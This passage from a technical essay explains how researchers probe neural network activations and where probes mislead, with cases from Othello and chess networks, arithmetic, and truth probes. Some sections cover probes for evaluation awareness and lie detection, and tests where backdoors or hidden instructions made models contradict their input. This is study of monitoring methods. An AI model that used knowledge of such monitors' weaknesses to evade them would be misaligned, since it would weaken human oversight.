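| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training data | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after more training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
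| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Before the additional training data, five of the six results were below that. A probe that ignored "not" completely would read a statement and its negation the same way, so it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. It would get only about 18% of negated facts right. The probes actually got 37% to 41% right, which is between that and chance. They seem to have relied partly on something that negation doesn't change, perhaps how well the main words of a statement go together.

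The second test added the original versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic to the probes' training data. For the test on negated facts, the added negations were 550 statements about companies. Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by between 1 and 23 percentage points. The model's activations had not changed, so the original training data caused at least some of the probes' errors.

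Accuracy never went above 63%, but the fault may lie with the probe rather than the network. The 550 negations made up only about one in thirty of the training statements, so a probe could misread most of them and still have a low average loss. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more negations would produce better probes. Their deeper worry is that training on labelled statements can always lead a probe to some other feature that happens to correlate with truth in those statements. LLaMA 30b may also have handled negation badly itself. Testing this would require comparing the probe's readings with the model's outputs about the same sentences.

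Later truth probes have the same weakness to different degrees. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and notes that they differ most in their training data. Some are called "deception probes" although their training data effectively teach them to detect lies, so a probe's name doesn't reliably indicate its target.

### The food and the service

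A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. In Yetman's view, the map doesn't represent the ink, because the ink plays no part in how anyone finds their way with the map. A probe, however, can use any information in the activation that correlates with its labels, even if the network doesn't use it. That includes information about a *nuisance attribute*, a property other than the target that correlates with the target and can change the probe's reading.

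Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument for why accuracy can fail to reveal this. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8, the second probe gives these scores:

| | Bad food | Good food |
|---|---|---|
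| Bad service | 0 | 0.8 |
| Good service | 1 | 1.8 |

Every review with good service scores at least 1, and every review with bad service scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both probes therefore rank the reviews perfectly by service, with an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the part about the food changes the second probe's score by 0.8 and doesn't change the first probe's score. Real scores are noisy, and the second probe's scores for good food with bad service and bad food with good service differ by only 0.2, so a little noise can reverse their order.

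Klein looked for such probes in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings:

- restaurant reviews, with service as the target and food as the nuisance attribute;
- biographies of surgeons and nurses, with occupation as the target and gender as the nuisance attribute;
- Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and negation as the nuisance attribute;
- Amazon reviews again, with the writer's references to themselves ("I", "my", "we") as the nuisance attribute.

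For each setting and model, there were 70 linear probes with different layers, types and configurations. Each was trained on samples of 2,000 texts in which the target and nuisance attributes agreed 90% of the time. The test used edits that changed only the nuisance attribute. People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. A probe's sensitivity is the average change in its score divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes, so a value of 1 means that the edits moved the score as much, on average, as a change of class would.

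In the restaurant reviews, the best probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best. When only the sentiment about the food changed, their "service" scores moved by 0.54 to 0.83 of the class gap. For Gemma the range was 0.25 to 0.63. In the biographies, editing gender moved the occupation scores of equally accurate Qwen probes by 0.09 to 0.42. Shifts in the two Amazon settings were smaller, at most 0.25. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

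This sensitivity to food leads to false readings. Among reviews in which service and food disagreed, the most accurate probes for Qwen ranked service with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.69, so some did worse than chance. Their high overall scores came from the other 90% of reviews. Editing the service instead did not reveal which probes were sensitive to food, because all the most accurate probes responded strongly to those edits, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19.

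Klein then retrained the probes on texts in which target and nuisance agreed only half the time. For the most accurate probes, net shifts in the biographies and both Amazon settings fell to within 0.08 of zero. The language models were unchanged, so most of the sensitivity had come from the probes' training data. References to the writer are further evidence of this. They appear about equally often in ordinary positive and negative reviews, but once the training data linked them to sentiment, the probes relied on them at least as much as on negation.

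The restaurant reviews were harder to fix. For Qwen, net shifts fell to between 0.02 and 0.28, but individual reviews' scores still moved by about 0.25, some up and some down. This seems to be partly because sentiment about food and about service lie in similar directions in the activations, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 (1 would mean the same direction). The edits may also have changed more than what the reviews said about the food. They were larger than the synonym swaps, and the two judges jointly accepted only 41% of them.

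If a false service reading persists after balanced training, the network may be partly confusing the two sentiments. But its later layers could also separate them using the small difference between their directions. Klein's tests cannot distinguish these possibilities because they measure which information in the text a probe's score tracks, not how the model uses that information.

Researchers who have nuisance labels but no edited texts can choose a probe that is less sensitive to the nuisance. Klein selected the probe that best ranked the target on texts where target and nuisance disagreed. The candidates included probes that did not use the directions most closely linked to the nuisance. For Qwen on restaurant reviews, this method reduced the chosen probe's sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34 and its AUROC by only 0.007.

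In the pawn example, the number of moves played is a nuisance attribute, because fewer pawns survive in later positions. Researchers could train the probe on positions in which e5 is occupied equally often at every stage of the game. If it then reads "pawn", the earlier "empty" probably came from the stage of the game and not from anything the network represented about e5. If it still reads "empty", the number of moves is a less likely cause, but researchers would have to repeat the test for any other suspected attribute, such as whether the rook's file is usually open in that opening.

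### A different way of announcing a test

The wording of the training prompts can determine what a probe reads. To find out whether a language model registers that someone is testing it, some researchers average its activations over prompts that announce a test and over prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe's reading is a new activation's position along that direction. The method doesn't specify how a prompt should announce a test.

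Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models better separate prompts that present a task as a test from prompts that present it as ordinary use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) compared six wordings of each kind, using the same tasks in all 36 combinations. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and separation score was +0.94 for one combination, −0.02 for another and −0.82 for a third. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the differences between combinations were not just noise, since a combination's result was largely the same on separate halves of the test items.

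The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using more tasks would therefore not have revealed the problem, because each wording produces its own stable direction.

Noël also found that a classifier that saw only which words the test items contained could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, without a language model. Any direction that responds to the format of a prompt can therefore score well. In eight comparisons with published scores, directions built with randomly flipped labels reached 70% to 116% of the published value.

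Given these results, a single reading of "not a test" is weak evidence about a model until probes with other wordings agree. The results don't show that the models fail to represent being tested. Othello labels are less sensitive to wording because the rules of the game determine them.

### Which layer to read

Researchers can also vary the layer they probe. In a *layer sweep*, they train the same kind of probe at every layer and compare the results on held-out inputs. With the original colour labels, nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT were wrong about 11.3% of squares at the first layer, 1.7% at the seventh and 4.6% at the eighth. Most of the first layer's false readings therefore disappear in later layers. At the first layer, the network has probably not finished computing the board, which is different from misrepresenting it.

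A sweep across layers also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains the information, and a probe at each one has a 5% chance of passing a significance test. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one layer passes would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real risk is lower. In one set of 15 models, Noël estimated that testing all the layers was equivalent to running between 4 and about 45 independent tests, depending on the model. Even four independent tests raise the risk to 19%.

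Studies that report only the best layer can therefore overstate their results. For those 15 models, Noël calculated that taking the maximum over layers would alone produce 30% of the typical published score. The study's main finding, that scores rise with model size, still held after correcting for this, with the correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56.

Which layer is best can be even less certain than how well it scores. Another study had reported that the best layer for detecting a test shifts with model size. But when Noël repeatedly resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the layers in a typical model and 83% in the most extreme one. Many layers had almost the same score, so small changes in the test items were enough to change which one ranked first.

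Choosing the layer after seeing the results is even worse when studying a single false reading. If probes at some layers read "pawn" on e5 and probes at others read "empty", a researcher could attribute the error to the probe or to the network by picking a layer. Researchers should choose the layer using other positions, before looking at the disputed one. Reporting the readings from all layers, as Barez and colleagues recommend, also shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

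### Which words to read

Probing every layer at the last token can still miss information held at other tokens, so low scores there are weak evidence that a model lacks the information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probed the last token of each prompt in six models. In five of them, probes worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance in all but the first few layers, so the study also averaged the probe's score over all tokens for that model.

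Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed two language models, BART and T5. In both, the part that reads the input can use later words as well as earlier ones, so the activation at an early word can reflect events further on in the text. Each text in one set begins by listing the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The probes had to read each beaker's final contents from the activations at its initial description. Linear probes got about 75% of beakers exactly right with either model, compared with 32.4% for always guessing the most common final contents.

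They then trained separate probes on single words, which were most accurate at words that described the right beaker, especially the word for its colour. At words about any other beaker, accuracy was barely above the 32.4% baseline. A probe attached to the neighbouring beaker's description would have given mostly false readings, even though the models encoded the information a few words away.

Position mattered much less in texts from a simple adventure game, with objects such as doors, keys and chests. For T5, the probes got all the facts right for 94.6% of objects and object pairs when they read from mentions of those objects, and for 93.2% when they read from mentions of other objects chosen at random. Reading from an object's last mention was somewhat more accurate than reading from its first (97.6% against 95.9%). Li and colleagues conclude that how local the information is depends on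 both the data and the model. Researchers therefore have to test several positions in each set of texts, because the best position in one doesn't predict the best position in another.

### Could the probe have found it?

If a false reading survives new labels, new data and a different layer, researchers still need a positive control before concluding that the information is missing. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes an experiment in which a careful negative result provided little evidence about the network, because the probe could not have succeeded.

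Sion gave a language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, a written description of a small network of paths and asked it to choose between two first steps. Sion then tested whether the model's activations just before its answer contained the states along the path it did not choose. The probe compared an activation with a fixed vector for each of six possible states. Problems came in closely related pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both. The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs correct, while independent guesses would get 1/36, or 2.8%. A simple classifier given only a few features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

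Sion had fixed the whole procedure in advance and tested it on new problems, so the failure did not come from choosing settings afterwards. But later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states whose names appeared in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen path. Other linear probes read the model's choice from its activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the problem was the fixed vectors rather than the activations. The vectors came from the states' names out of context. Those names were random, and the probe had no good way to connect them to places in the network of paths.

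Replacing the fixed vectors with the model's activations at each name made the probe much more sensitive. It identified the first state on the chosen path with about 96% accuracy, and the state on the unchosen path in up to 82% of single problems. However, the probe could have found the unchosen state by elimination, because only two states were possible at that step, one on each path. A control that used elimination was right on 81.8% of pairs, while the probe was right on 68.8%.

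Sion therefore designed new pairs of problems in which the chosen path and the vectors for the candidate states were identical, but the unchosen path continued through a different state. The probe could no longer find the answer by elimination, and guessing would be right half the time. This time, a positive control required the probe to pick the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. The first version reached only 39.9%. Its accuracy on the unchosen path was 47.9%, which Sion classed as inconclusive.

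Part of the problem was the layer. Sion first chose layer 56 for its scores on the unchosen path, although those scores were close to chance at every layer. In the next version, Sion used only the positive control to choose the layer, which led to layer 40. This also avoids the risk of picking a layer because it gives the desired result for the target. With the new layer and more training data, accuracy on the control rose to 88.6%. Accuracy on the unchosen path was 52.1%, not clearly different from chance.

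The two results for the unchosen path, 47.9% and 52.1%, are similar, but the second is better evidence because it comes from a probe that could read related facts from the same model. It still doesn't show that the information was absent, as Sion acknowledges, because the control may have been easier than the target. A closer comparison tested whether the probe could identify how the chosen path continued, again with identical vectors for the candidates. The probe was right 71.2% of the time, which suggests that it could detect this kind of fact. However, Sion made this comparison after seeing the main results, and it used only 26 groups of problems.

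A positive control for the pawn on e5 should be as hard to read as the target. Researchers could find similarly unusual positions in which the network's moves show that it tracks a pawn on another square, such as d4. They could then train the same kind of probe at the same layer to read that square. If the probe reads d4 correctly in those positions but no probe can read e5, missing information becomes a serious explanation. If the probe also fails on d4, its failure on e5 is not evidence about what the network represents.

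## Comparing probe readings with the network's outputs

A positive control shows that a probe can detect a certain kind of fact, but it doesn't show what happened on an input the network got wrong. To find out, researchers collect inputs the network got wrong and check whether the probe's readings are wrong on those inputs too.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* describes how ambiguous such comparisons can be. Probing had shown that language models track the changing state of the world to some extent in simple procedural texts, but a test based on the models' predictions gave different results. The models were therefore "either not capturing the world state or not using it".

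### Two answers in one activation

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* studied Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. The model made 3,329 mistakes in 319,972 sums, about 1%, and all but one affected the hundreds digit. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so it computes the hundreds digit from the activation at the equals sign. The probes read that activation and predicted only the hundreds digit.

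The experiment used 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained the probes on 70% of them. One set of probes learned to predict the digit the model would write, and another learned to predict the correct digit. Three designs worked well: a network with 512 hidden units, a logistic probe with one weighted sum per digit, and a circular probe. The circular probe treats two weighted sums as the coordinates of a point and reads the digit from the point's angle, like a clock hand on a dial with ten hours. In the last four or five of the model's 26 layers, these probes predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with over 90%.

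The second figure covers both the sums the model got right and those it got wrong. A probe that copied the model's own digit would score about 50%, so the probes for the correct digit must have read something other than that digit. If they made no mistakes on the sums the model got right, 90% accuracy overall would mean 80% accuracy on the sums it got wrong.

The probes for the model's own digit provide a useful control. At the last layer, the model computes its next digit by rescaling the activation the probes read and multiplying it by one table of weights. A linear probe could therefore read the digit from that activation, but the probes still got about 8% of cases wrong. Those mistakes are decoding errors, perhaps caused by having only 560 training examples. If the probes for the correct digit had similar error rates, decoding errors alone could explain them.

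The probe's success in predicting the correct digit has two possible explanations. The activation may contain the correct sum, which the model then fails to output. Or it may contain only the two numbers, and the probe has learned to add them. This would take little computation, since the sum's hundreds digit depends only on the hundreds digits of the two numbers and whether there is a carry.

To separate the explanations, the researchers trained probes with hidden units to read the original numbers at layer 5. These probes got individual digits right 88% to 100% of the time. A probe that could add the numbers itself should also have predicted the sum at layer 5, but accuracy on the sum became high only in deeper layers. The paper concludes that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and that the evidence doesn't justify saying they recover a clean copy of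 it.

This argument is good but not conclusive, because the model may store the original numbers differently at layer 5 and layer 25. With 560 examples, a probe might learn addition from one form but not the other. It seems unlikely that the probe is adding in the simplest way, by taking a single weighted sum of numbers stored as plain magnitudes, because probes limited to a weighted sum did badly at every layer. A stronger test would adapt Jin and Rinard's idea of altering the rules, by training probes at the deep layers to predict something the model has no reason to compute, such as the difference between the two numbers. If the probes learned the difference as easily as the sum, they would probably be doing the arithmetic themselves.

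If the probe for the model's digit and the probe for the correct digit disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake, so comparing them can serve as an error detector. The best detectors were close to 95% accurate on a test in which half the answers were wrong, but in ordinary use only about 1% would be. Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. In 10,000 ordinary sums, it would flag about 99 of the 104 errors and about 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would be correct. When a network is rarely wrong, most disagreements between a good probe and the network are the probe's errors.

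The same detectors also worked on additions within longer word problems. Among 685 steps, roughly half of them wrong, one detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Prompting the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones. If the activations did contain the correct results, the model could seldom use them, even on a second attempt.

### A word the model has read but does not repeat

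Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied a retrieval task that requires no arithmetic from the probe. A prompt assigns the word "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then asks for the first key's word. The filler repeats the competing word 12 times. There are about 50 possible words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time. Karim and colleagues call a wrong answer a *procedural hallucination*, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. They separate cases where the model picks the wrong one of the possible words from cases where it writes something else.

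They trained a linear probe on half of all trials to predict the correct word from the activation at the point where the model answers. They then tested it on trials from the other half in which the model had picked a wrong word. A harder version of the task gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent, with 800 trials per row:

| Task | Filler length (tokens) | Model's accuracy | Final-layer probe's accuracy where the model chose a wrong word |
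|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9 | 35.4 |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The paper's main figure of 74% comes from the most favourable of these conditions, with roughly 200 test trials. All four results are well above 2%, but that baseline is too low. In the two-key task, only two of the possible words appear as values. A probe could detect traces of both and learn to discount the one the filler keeps repeating. It would then find "apple" even if nothing in the activation linked "apple" to the first key. Sion's first probes could find the unchosen state by elimination in much the same way. In the task with three values, 35.4% is about what guessing among the three would give.

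The choice of layer also affects the probe's accuracy. In the condition with 73.9% accuracy at the final layer, a probe at the middle layer got only 8.3%. Someone who probed only the middle layer might have concluded that the word was no longer available to the model, but later attention steps could still retrieve it from earlier in the text.

Karim and colleagues also express the mismatch in terms of information. Let V be the correct word, H the final activation and Y the model's choice among the possible words. They call I(V;H) the available information and I(V;Y) the used information. By the data-processing inequality, any probe f satisfies

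I(V;H) − I(V;Y) ≥ I(V;f(H)) − I(V;Y)

so if a probe's readings carry more information about the word than the model's choices do, the model has left some information unused. To estimate the amounts, they use Fano's inequality, which gives the least information compatible with an error rate ε when there are M equally likely words:

log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

Here h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.45 for the model's choices and 2.32 for the probe in the best condition. The paper treats the probe's figure as a rough guide because it covers only the trials where the model was wrong.

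The 0.45 figure is a minimum, and the model's choices may carry more information, so subtracting it from 2.32 doesn't give a lower limit on how much information went unused. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the available information is always complete, so the probe's accuracy matters only as evidence that a linear probe can use some of it.

In a separate experiment, Karim and colleagues restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised the model's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can therefore parse the question and answer it when the assignment is stated nearby. But each restatement supplies the assignment again, so the result doesn't show whether the original activation had linked the right word to the right key.

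*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) introduced probes that test for that kind of link. After a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes have to recover who has which job, so detecting the four words is not enough. In tests where hidden instructions, planted backdoors or gender bias led models to contradict the text, the decoded facts matched the text more closely than the models' answers did. This is better evidence that the models had connected the facts correctly, although it still doesn't show what their later layers did with them.

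### Stories in which smoking prevents cancer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for cases where a probe read the correct answer to a question about causes but the network gave the wrong one. They took their questions from CLadder, a collection of short stories with yes-or-no questions. In some stories, the evidence contradicts common sense, for example by implying that smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer is then the one that follows from the story.

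One study trained linear probes on stories that agree with common sense and tested them on 80 items that contradict it. In nine language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recovered the answer that the story supports with 97% to 100% accuracy. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Two of the models answered yes to every item, so their answers did not depend on the stories.

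To check for memorisation, Ding and Zhang gave each pair of cause and effect a random label and retrained the probes. Average accuracy fell by 30 to 36 percentage points (the probes' selectivity), to between 64% and 69%. For each model, none of the 20 random assignments did as well as the real labels.

This selectivity is less impressive than it looks. Only 13 of 31 pairs occurred in both training and test items, and a probe can only guess the random label of a pair it has never seen. If all 31 pairs were equally common in the test, a perfect memoriser would average

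13/31 + ½ × 18/31 ≈ 71%

The probes came close to this limit, so they memorised nearly everything that the control allowed. The control rules out the possibility that they got the real items right merely by memorising an answer for each pair, but Ding and Zhang acknowledge that it doesn't remove every shortcut based on wording.

Each item had a reversed version, which asked whether the effect causes the cause, so the correct reading changed with the question's direction. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting that direction, a shortcut that doesn't require working out what the story implied. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label was partly confounded with the question's format, and they base their claim about what the probe reads on a more controlled set of questions.

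The controlled set has six groups of 24 questions, which separate direct causes from shared causes and mere correlations. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right on every question. These results are better evidence that the probe reads something about causes. But the model gave no wrong answers, so the results can't show that its activations are right when its outputs are wrong.

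The same experiments include a clear decoding error. When Ding and Zhang left two related groups of questions out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3% (2 of 24 questions). The network still answered all 24 correctly. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the probe was systematically reading the opposite of the truth. The network could hardly have answered every question correctly if it had misrepresented the stories, so the likely cause is the probe's training data.

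The answer format also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 26% of the items that contradict common sense when asked for yes or no, but 99% when asked to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and one from effect to cause. The correct arrow was always option A, but a simple preference for A can't explain the result, because the model chose A only about 38% of the time when A was "Yes" and B was "No".

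In one respect, this comparison is better evidence than the probe's readings, because the model's own later layers produced the correct answers. They can evidently extract what caused what from a story that contradicts common sense. But a new question also produces new activations, so the result doesn't show that this information was available in the activation behind the original wrong answer. When Ding and Zhang changed the original activations only along the probed direction, the answers did not reliably change.

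### Attacking the board probe

Researchers can also search for inputs that produce false readings and then see whether the network fails. Balogh and Jelasity did this with an opponent that plays White against a chess network. At each turn, the opponent tries every legal move, runs the network on each resulting game, and measures the board probe's loss. It plays the move with the highest loss, and the network replies. The attack succeeds if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. Each network faced the opponent from 1,000 openings.

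The attack made the probes much less accurate, but it was not especially good at making the networks fail. One network, trained on 10 million random games, failed in 54% of games against the opponent that attacked the probe and in 67% against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. An opponent that looked directly for the moves most likely to draw an illegal reply succeeded in 97% of games. In all 12 networks trained on random games, attacking the probe caused fewer failures than playing at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board the probe reads has little causal connection with the network's moves.

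The length of the games makes this comparison misleading. After the opening, games with the 10-million-game network lasted 44 moves on average when the opponent attacked the probe, and 107 when the opponent played at random. Attacking the probe therefore led to about 12 failures per 1,000 moves, compared with 6 for random play. Many of the networks also broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in their training data, and the longer random-play games are more likely to reach that point. One type of failure, an illegal move by the network, occurred in 13% of games when the opponent attacked the probe and 9% when the opponent played at random. So positions that are hard for the probe seem to be somewhat harder for this network too. That could be because the network uses the same board information as the probe, or because strange positions are difficult for both.

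Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. If a false board had caused a move, the move should usually fit that board. Across their 24 networks, between 2.3% and 57.5% of illegal moves did. (A sentence in the paper describes these as moves that were illegal on both boards, but the table's caption describes them as legal on the probe's board, and only that fits the argument.)

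The table gives the figures for networks trained to predict the next token, with the probes' accuracy on pieces in ordinary games. Some probes were trained after the network was finished, and others jointly with it. All figures are in per cent.

| Training games | Separate probe: accuracy on pieces | Separate probe: illegal moves that fit its board | Joint probe: accuracy on pieces | Joint probe: illegal moves that fit its board |
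|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 60 | 38.6 | 95 | 36.5 |
| 2 million random | 79 | 27.9 | 100 | 10.7 |
| 10 million random | 88 | 14.4 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 75 | 30.5 | 97 | 25.8 |
| 8 million with the chess engine Stockfish | 89 | 18.1 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 16 million from Lichess | 92 | 19.3 | 100 | 2.3 |

The low percentages show that false readings cannot explain most of the illegal moves by the other networks in the table, as in the earlier Lichess result. They are weaker evidence about whether a network uses the board information that the probe reads. If a probe read every square correctly, no illegal move would be legal on its board, so the percentage would be zero whether or not the network used that information. The most accurate probes do tend to have the lowest percentages.

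A more informative test would use only positions where the probe had misread a square that mattered to the move. It would also measure, as a baseline, how often a randomly chosen illegal move would be legal on the same misread board. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell whether the 38.6% arose because the network used the same wrong board that the probe read, or because the probe's board had so many mistakes that many illegal moves would be legal on it.

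Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradient of the board probe's loss with the gradient of the network's loss on its next token. The gradient of a loss with respect to an activation is the direction in which a small change to the activation increases the loss fastest. If the probe and the network relied on the same features in the same way, a change that made the board reading worse would usually make the move prediction worse too, and the gradients would point in similar directions. But their average cosine was between 0 and 0.034 in all 24 networks, so they were almost at right angles. Joint training with a probe did not bring them closer.

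A cosine near 1 was unlikely, however, because the probe's loss covers all 64 squares, while a single move may depend on only a few. Suppose each square had its own direction, at right angles to the others, and all contributed equally to the probe's gradient. Even if the next move depended entirely on one square, that square's direction would have a cosine of only 1/√64, or 0.125, with the whole gradient. The measured cosines are smaller still, which supports the view that the probe and the move predictor use mostly different information. But the average could also be small because positive and negative values from different positions cancel.

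A bigger limitation is that all of these probes read the network's last layer. Its activation goes almost directly into the next-token prediction, so by then the network has done most of its work on the move. In Karvonen's 8-layer chess network, the board was easiest to read at layer 6. A network could use its board in the middle layers to work out which moves are legal, then not use the board information that remains in the last layer. The results are evidence that this remaining information has little effect on the next move, but they don't show that the network didn't use a board earlier. To test that, one could repeat the gradient comparison at a middle layer, calculating the move predictor's gradient through all the later layers.

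### Measuring the probe's error separately

In principle, researchers could measure how inaccurate the probe is and attribute any remaining error to the network. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that looks suited to this, using world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change in response to actions. One of these models predicts future activations rather than pictures, so the researchers use a probe to turn each predicted activation into positions they can check.

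In an environment called TwoRooms, Shi and colleagues changed only where the moving agent started. The average error in the agent's predicted future position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's own error, measured separately, rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels. They conclude that readout error alone does not explain the failure. They don't attribute a definite number of pixels to the world model, and they describe their results for this model as an evaluation of the whole pipeline from prediction to readout.

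That caution is justified, because subtracting 1.66 from 89.0 would not give the world model's error. Let y be the true future position, s the position that the predicted activation stands for, and r the probe's reading of that activation. Then

|r − y| ≤ |r − s| + |s − y|

The left side is the error of the whole pipeline. On the right, |r − s| is the probe's error on the predicted activation and |s − y| is the world model's error. We can't measure |r − s| because we have no independent label for s, the position that the predicted activation stands for. We can measure the probe's error on activations from real scenes with known positions, but a badly wrong prediction may produce an activation unlike any from a real scene, and the probe may be much less accurate on it. The two errors can also partly cancel, so their sum may exceed the total error.

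Still, a small error on real scenes rules out the simplest alternative, that the probe reads positions badly for this starting point in general. To cause most of the 89-pixel error, the probe would have to fail specifically on the predicted activations. Shi and colleagues also tested a second world model without a probe, by comparing its predicted visual features with those of the real future. This avoids readout error, but a distance between features is harder to interpret than a distance in pixels.

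### What the comparison can settle without an intervention

When a probe reads an activation correctly but the network's output is wrong, this is good evidence that the information could be decoded from that activation, provided that the probe could not have computed the answer itself or found it by elimination. This makes it less likely that the information was missing, but it doesn't rule out misrepresentation. A probe can recover the truth while later layers act on something false, as in the invented chess network that reversed its value for e5 after queenside castling.

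When the reading is wrong and the output is right, the comparison can be more conclusive if several outputs depend on the misread square. Suppose a probe reads e5 as "empty", but the network treats rook and bishop moves through e5 as blocked and gives a high probability to advancing the pawn on e5. Those outputs would be very hard to explain if the network as a whole represented the square as empty. The probe is probably at fault, although the activation it reads could still misrepresent the square if later layers get the correct value from another position in the sequence.

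When the probe's reading and the network's move are both wrong, the cause may be coincidence or a shared cause, as with the rook move, rather than misrepresentation by the network. Researchers can test for each. Suppose the network plays an illegal move in 2% of positions and the probe misreads a relevant square in 2%. If the errors were independent, the probe would misread a relevant square in only 2% of the positions with illegal moves. A rate of 30% in those positions would rule out coincidence. To test for a shared cause, researchers could look at equally unusual positions where the network plays legally. If the probe misreads relevant squares just as often in those positions, its misreadings have no special connection with the illegal moves.

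It also helps to check whether the probe's misreading matches the network's error. An illegal move through e5 fits the reading "empty", but not "black knight". If the misreadings were much more common before illegal moves than in comparable positions, and several outputs fitted the same false value, misrepresentation by the network would become the leading explanation. The comparison still could not show that the later layers took that value from the information the probe reads, because it doesn't change that information alone.

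## Interventions that test what the network uses

A network can carry information that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks with the task, because it never varied. A probe then read tense from these networks' activations for other sentences, where tense varied. With one network design, the probe was 82.79% accurate, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses.

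Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task in which networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

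If a network doesn't use some information, a false reading of that information cannot explain a wrong output. Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on its activations.

### Erasing, rewriting and patching

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a linear probe for e5 multiplies them by the weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "pawn" and a negative one means "empty". In the game with the illegal rook move, the activation is h = (−0.4, −2.2). Its score is −0.24 − 1.76 = −2, so the probe reads "empty".

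*Erasing* removes the part of the activation that the probe reads. For a probe with one set of weights, the edit is a projection:

P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

h_erased = Ph

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and the other term takes away the component along w. In the example wᵀw = 1, so

h_erased = (−0.4, −2.2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. An activation of (2, 1), which the probe reads as "pawn" with a score of 2, also becomes (0.8, −0.6), so the downstream layers now receive the same activation in both cases.

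Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, and after one projection a new probe can often find the property along another direction. *Iterative null-space projection*, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on the result until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label. The complete edit is the product of all the projections, P_m … P₂P₁. Many rounds may not be necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of the method with a single projection based on class averages for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection blocked linear probes about as well and disturbed the rest of the vectors less.

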